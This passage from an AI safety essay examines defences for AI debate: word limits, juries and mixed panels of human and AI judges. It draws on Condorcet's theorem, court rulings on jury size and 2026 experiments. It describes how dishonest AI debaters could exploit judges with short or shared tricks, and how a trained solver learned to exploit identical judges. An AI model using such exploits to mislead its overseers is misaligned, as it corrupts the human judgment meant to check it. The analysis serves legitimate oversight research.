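Verification shows that a quotation is real, but not that it is representative. A debater can quote a character's lie, or leave out the sentence in which the character admits to it. The opponent can quote the missing sentence if the word limit leaves room. Many questions have no text to quote from. Khan and colleagues suggest simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics, but note that some of a model's knowledge may be hard to cite.

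Giving judges time to reflect is the safeguard with the least evidence. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected belief bias and one in which it didn't, but nobody in those studies was trying to exploit the bias. The effects of AI persuasion on opinions mostly faded over several months, but that doesn't show what a day's delay would do.

### What a limit costs the honest side

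Suppose a dishonest debater needs at least *e* words for an exploit, and an honest debater needs at least *h* words to explain the truth. A limit of *L* words stops the exploit without silencing the honest debater only if

*h* ≤ *L* < *e*.

No word limit can block an exploit that is shorter than the explanation without also blocking the explanation. A limit is a good defence against exploits that depend on length or repetition, because they need many words, but anchoring needs only one number. For an unfamiliar exploit, nobody knows *e*, the number of words it needs.

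Irving and colleagues proposed keeping statements short so that no debater could take over a person's mind with a single statement. This seems reasonable for an attack that ambitious, but they didn't test it. A debater can win just by swaying the judge toward one of two answers that the judge may already find about equally plausible, and one well-chosen sentence might be enough to do that.

A 50-word message is also much larger than the tiny inputs Christiano had in mind. If a debater has ten sensible choices for each word, the message can take 10⁵⁰ forms, and he already felt unsafe with 10³⁰ questions. The comparison is rough, because he was counting questions drawn at random, but no team could test a judge on more than a minute fraction of such messages. A short exploit would be much easier to isolate than one in a long argument, because researchers who suspected it could remove a phrase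 at a time and see when the verdict changed.

The rules of debate can reduce *h*. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, so an honest debater could respond only to the weakest. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. But if the dishonest debater makes an emotionally convincing argument and the honest debater refutes a different one, the judge may still be tempted to believe the unanswered argument.

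Researchers could compare limits without training new debaters each time. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a method in which a model writes several solutions to each question and several critiques of each solution, and a judge estimates which side would win each pairing of solution and critique. With 16 solutions and 16 critiques of each, the judge makes 256 estimates per question. Researchers can then find the most damaging critique of each solution, and the solution whose most damaging critique is least likely to win. Repeating this with different word limits on questions with known answers would show which limit makes the judge most accurate. The paper describes success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

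## Juries and panels of judges as a defence

Since a word limit may not stop a short exploit, developers could also show each debate to several judges and follow the majority verdict, hoping that whatever fools one judge won't fool the others. Whether this works depends mostly on how similar the judges' mistakes are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a jury that has to choose between two answers, one of which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

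- Competence: every juror is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one juror is right makes no difference to how likely the others are to be right.

If the number of jurors *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. Under the two conditions, this probability rises towards certainty as the jury grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so more tosses make a correct majority more likely. If each juror is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three jurors and 97% with seven.

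The theorem also implies that if each juror is right slightly less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### One exploit and many jurors

Suppose jurors are right 80% of the time when nobody tricks them. A dishonest debater has an exploit that fools any given juror with probability 0.2, and a fooled juror always votes for the wrong answer. A single juror is then right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). How much a panel improves on this depends on whether the exploit fools all the jurors at once or each one independently.

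| Jurors | Exploit fools all or none | Exploit fools each separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 72% | 70% |
| 7 | 77% | 78% |
| 25 | 80% | 93% |
| 51 | 80% | 98% |

An exploit that fools every juror at once in a fifth of debates limits a panel to at most 80% accuracy, however many people vote. If the exploit fools each juror separately, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as jurors are added. Having independent jurors therefore protects a panel more than having many of them. With seven jurors, accuracy in the two cases differs by only about one percentage point, so an experiment with small panels could easily miss the difference.

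Independence between jurors stops helping when an exploit is strong enough. If the exploit fools each juror separately with probability 0.5, each is right only 40% of the time, and a panel of seven is right 29% of the time. If it instead fooled all the jurors or none, with the same probability, the panel would be right 48% of the time. In this example, a large panel is useful only if the exploit works on fewer than 37.5% of jurors, because above that the average juror is wrong more often than right.

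A shared exploit also makes unanimity suspicious. When the exploit in the table fools all or none of seven jurors, a unanimous verdict is wrong 54% of the time. A six-to-one verdict is right 99.9% of the time, because a single dissent shows that the exploit failed. The Talmud has a rule that a court must acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge finds him guilty. The more usual view is that each extra vote for guilt strengthens the case for conviction. *When consensus acquits* links that view to the assumption that the judges' impressions are independent.

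### Evidence that every juror shares

Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes become correlated whenever something influences several jurors at once, such as a lying witness, a shared set of concepts or a hot room. According to Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, this arguably happens in every courtroom, because all the jurors' votes depend on a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, even a thousand competent jurors will reach the same wrong verdict.

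Theorists can restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared influences. Among trials with the same convincing liar, for example, knowing that one juror was wrong may not help us predict whether another was. But jurors are probably wrong more often than right in those trials, so the competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because holding fixed the facts that make independence plausible tends to make competence implausible. Likewise, in the exploit example, jurors are independent once we know whether the shared exploit has worked, but none of them is competent when it has.

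This problem is worse in a debate than in a trial because all the judges read the same transcript, which the debaters wrote. A lawyer has to work with whatever witnesses and documents exist, whereas a debater can choose every word with the judges' common weaknesses in mind.

### What courts know about jury size

Juries in England and America traditionally had twelve members. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a robbery conviction by a jury of six. The Court called the number twelve a historical accident and found no discernible difference between the results of larger and smaller juries. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), it ruled that five jurors were too few for a criminal trial. Justice Blackmun cited research suggesting that smaller juries deliberate less well, make more mistakes and represent minorities less often. Much of this research compared juries of six with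 juries of twelve, so it counted against *Williams* too, but the Court kept six as the minimum.

In 1997, Michael Saks and Mollie Marti pooled 17 studies of six-person and twelve-person juries, covering about 2,000 juries. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and more often failed to agree. They may also have remembered the testimony better. These are reasons to expect better verdicts from twelve people, but we can't tell from them how much more often the larger juries were right.

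The sociologist Hans Zeisel, who co-wrote *The American Jury*, calculated that if one person in ten belongs to some minority, 72% of twelve-person juries will include at least one member of it, compared with 47% of six-person juries. The same figures hold if one person in ten is immune to a particular exploit. A jury of twelve has a 34% chance of including at least two immune people, and a jury of six has an 11% chance.

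A second immune juror could matter a great deal. In *Williams*, the Court suggested that jurors in the minority respond to the proportion of people against them, which would make a five-to-one split equivalent to a ten-to-two split. But in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people facing a group that gave an obviously wrong answer were much less likely to go along with it if they had one ally.

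Even so, dissenting jurors rarely win. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries. When the first ballot was split, the majority side went on to win nearly nine times in ten. The minority won about one time in 25, and the other juries failed to agree. Jurors often discuss a case before the first ballot, so some persuasion may have happened by then. But if eight of twelve jurors have fallen for an exploit by the first ballot, the other four probably won't change their minds.

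If a jury has to be unanimous, a few unpersuaded jurors can prevent a verdict. Developers could use the same rule and discard any debate that divides the panel of judges. This would protect them from exploits that fool most judges, but not from exploits that fool all of them. It would also discard many honest debates about hard questions.

### Votes by people who read a debate

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that diverse juries might reduce judge hacking in recursive debates. Carro and colleagues tested panels later that year in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific or technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

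Each question offered a true statement and a false one. For example, people had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, writing up to 100 words each per round. People answered before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

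| Who decided | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person with a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person with a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority of three people with a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people with a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People who read a debate became significantly more accurate. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. People who talked to a single adviser became no more accurate, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

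The evidence for debate is weaker than the improvement in accuracy suggests. People in the debate condition happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, but because there were only 92 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The difference between their final accuracy and the 48.8% reached by people with a single adviser could also be due to chance.

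The voting figures also need caution, because the researchers simulated the votes by putting people who had judged the same debate separately into 72 groups of three. Individually, these 216 people improved by 13 percentage points. The majority vote improved by 19 points, partly because voting exaggerates the average judge's tendency, making the groups less accurate than their members while most people were wrong and more accurate once most were right.

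About 59% of the people in the conditions that supplied the groups chose the right answer after reading a debate. Under Condorcet's theorem, three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, close to the observed 62.5%. The result fits the theorem, but 72 groups are too few to rule out a good deal of shared error. Voting added only about four points, so most of the improvement came from the debate.

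Weighting votes by confidence gave the best final accuracy, but its lead of about three points over simple voting existed before the debate. Accuracy rose by 19 points with both methods.

In another condition, small groups discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. This is what we would expect if people were mostly reassuring each other. Real juries deliberate for much longer and about much more evidence, so they may gain more.

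Anthropic had trained the debaters in all these results for general use. Nobody had trained them to win in front of these judges, and each had to defend the statement it was given. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore shows how panels handle ordinary persuasion, and its authors acknowledge that it doesn't cover the worst-case arguments a debater could find.

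### Panels of AI judges

The same researchers ran panels of three and seven AI judges. Uniform panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the researchers also gave these judges different demographic descriptions. Each judge's instructions included a true or false general belief about the topic, so the researchers could control how many panel members started out misinformed.

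Going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement under any method of deciding. A simple majority was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Adding judges couldn't remove errors that had a common source, as the results for panels with a misinformed majority show. When two of three judges had started with the false belief, the majority was right only 12% of the time, and the debate didn't change this. When four of seven had started with it, the majority was right 21% of the time.

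Discussion made the AI judges conform. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges changed their answers, but only 5% of majority judges did. The consensus requirement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

In uniform panels of three, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer somewhat more often (26%) than minority judges who were wrong adopted the right one (18%), even though those who were right had been more confident. This difference was not statistically reliable. In diverse panels of seven the pattern clearly reversed, with 11% of correct minority judges giving way and 28% of mistaken ones correcting themselves. Discussion raised the accuracy of those diverse panels from 58% to 64%, whereas the accuracy of uniform panels of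 seven fell from 51% to 48%.

This is fairly good evidence that diversity makes discussion more useful. We can't tell which sort of diversity was responsible, since the diverse panels varied in both models and demographic descriptions. The researchers also didn't test diverse panels that voted without discussion, which would have tested Condorcet's theorem more directly.

Google DeepMind's training experiments had already shown that a panel of identical judges offers little protection against a debater that learns. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so it was in effect a panel of eight copies, but when there was no critic, the solver still learned to exploit it.

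### Mistakes that different models share

A panel of different models is independent only if the models make different mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small language models the correct answers to problems and asked them to judge whether solutions were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried every jury of three from the five best judges, and majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points.

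A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 89% of the time, would be right about 97% of the time. The actual panel scored seven points lower, which suggests that these models mostly failed on the same solutions, although the five best judges came from only two model families. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the automatic marking that Laddha and colleagues used as their standard, since a mistake there would look like an error by every judge at once. When the models discussed their verdicts, accuracy fell in every arrangement the researchers tried.

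Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this more directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared models that write out their reasoning with "decision models", which only return a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds marked material such as essays and chatbot replies against fixed criteria. Because the two kinds work so differently, we might expect them to make different mistakes.

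The researchers had three language models from different companies judge the 84 items that one decision model, Jev, had got wrong with the most confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. With a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many of Jev's errors. Pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

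The human markers had disagreed with each other on many of these items, so the models' shared answer may sometimes have been reasonable. This doesn't explain the errors on items where the markers all agreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies. Another study they cite found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. If this continues, developers who replace the judges on a panel with better ones may get fewer errors, but voting may correct a smaller share of them. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite evidence that juries of small models from different companies can reduce bias, so mixing models is probably still better than using copies of one.

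### Designing a jury for debate

Voudouris and colleagues asked how developers should design juries for debate: how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse the judges are, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for people who had read a debate. Overall, 61% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Confidence was a poor guide for AI judges with a false starting belief, which were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Weighting votes by confidence could also backfire when a debater has an exploit, because a judge who has fallen for a very convincing trick may well be the most confident on the panel. If that judge had a confidence of 95, their vote would outweigh those of two unsure judges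 with a confidence of 45 each.

These experiments offer little support for deliberation, except among diverse AI judges. Collecting secret votes before any discussion would be sensible, because it would show developers how divided the panel was and preserve the original votes in case the discussion led everyone to the same mistake.

Panels that mix people and AI models seem promising because an argument that exploits human psychology may not work on a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* included groups of one person and two AI models, but the researchers told each model which statement to defend, so the models acted more like extra debaters than judges. The people's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance.

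How a mixed panel counts its votes would matter too. If four people and three AI judges decide by simple majority, an exploit that fools all the people decides the verdict. Developers could instead require a majority of the people and a majority of the AI judges to agree. If one exploit fools the people 20% of the time, another fools the AI judges 20% of the time, and the two work independently, both would succeed in only 4% of debates. In another 32%, only one would succeed, and the disagreement between the two groups would usually reveal that something was wrong.

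A debater training against such a panel would have reason to look for arguments that work on both human and AI judges, or to combine a separate exploit for each in one speech. Some tricks may carry over, since the manipulated detective-story debates that had swayed AI judges also swayed people. But the researchers didn't show people the debates that had failed to sway AI judges, so we can't tell how much the two kinds of judge have in common.

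### Whether people differ enough from each other

Members of a panel can differ in age, education, politics and profession. This diversity should help against arguments that appeal to one group's beliefs, or that succeed only because the judge has never studied statistics. It is much less likely to help against arguments that exploit something nearly all human minds share.

A panel of judges and jurors would still be open to anchoring, which affects both trial judges and mock jurors. Some altered pictures also fooled most of the people who glimpsed them. Voting can't correct an error that most of the panel makes, and adding more people would make the wrong verdict more likely.

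Most effects on judgment are far weaker than that, and a panel copes better with weak effects, though it can also magnify them. Suppose a trick about as strong as those in the detective stories lowers each judge's accuracy from 70% to 61%. If the judges' errors are independent, the accuracy of a seven-judge majority vote falls from 87% to about 73%. The panel loses more accuracy than each judge does, but the manipulated panel is still slightly more accurate than a single unmanipulated judge.

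People may also vary more than these experiments suggest. Everyone in the study of 507 people spoke English as a first language and was recruited through the same website. In the 1960s, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported that people in some societies were much less susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Researchers still dispute why. If susceptibility to even a simple visual illusion differs between populations, susceptibility to some exploits of reasoning might too, and a panel drawn from many countries could include people who resist them.

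Training would work against this sort of variety. A debater that needs a majority gains nothing from a trick that fools only a few members of the panel. If developers draw the judges at random from a large pool, tricks that depend on one person's quirks will rarely win debates, and training will favour tricks that work on almost everybody. A panel therefore removes many exploits but leaves those that target weaknesses the judges share.

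Judges might make independent errors in ordinary debates and still share a weakness that no debater has used, so counting votes on those debates cannot show how common shared weaknesses are. To find out, researchers could train debaters against one group of judges and then test the resulting arguments on people from other countries, people with other training, and AI judges that were not used in training the debaters. If most of the successful tricks also worked on the new judges, adding those judges to the panel would provide little protection.
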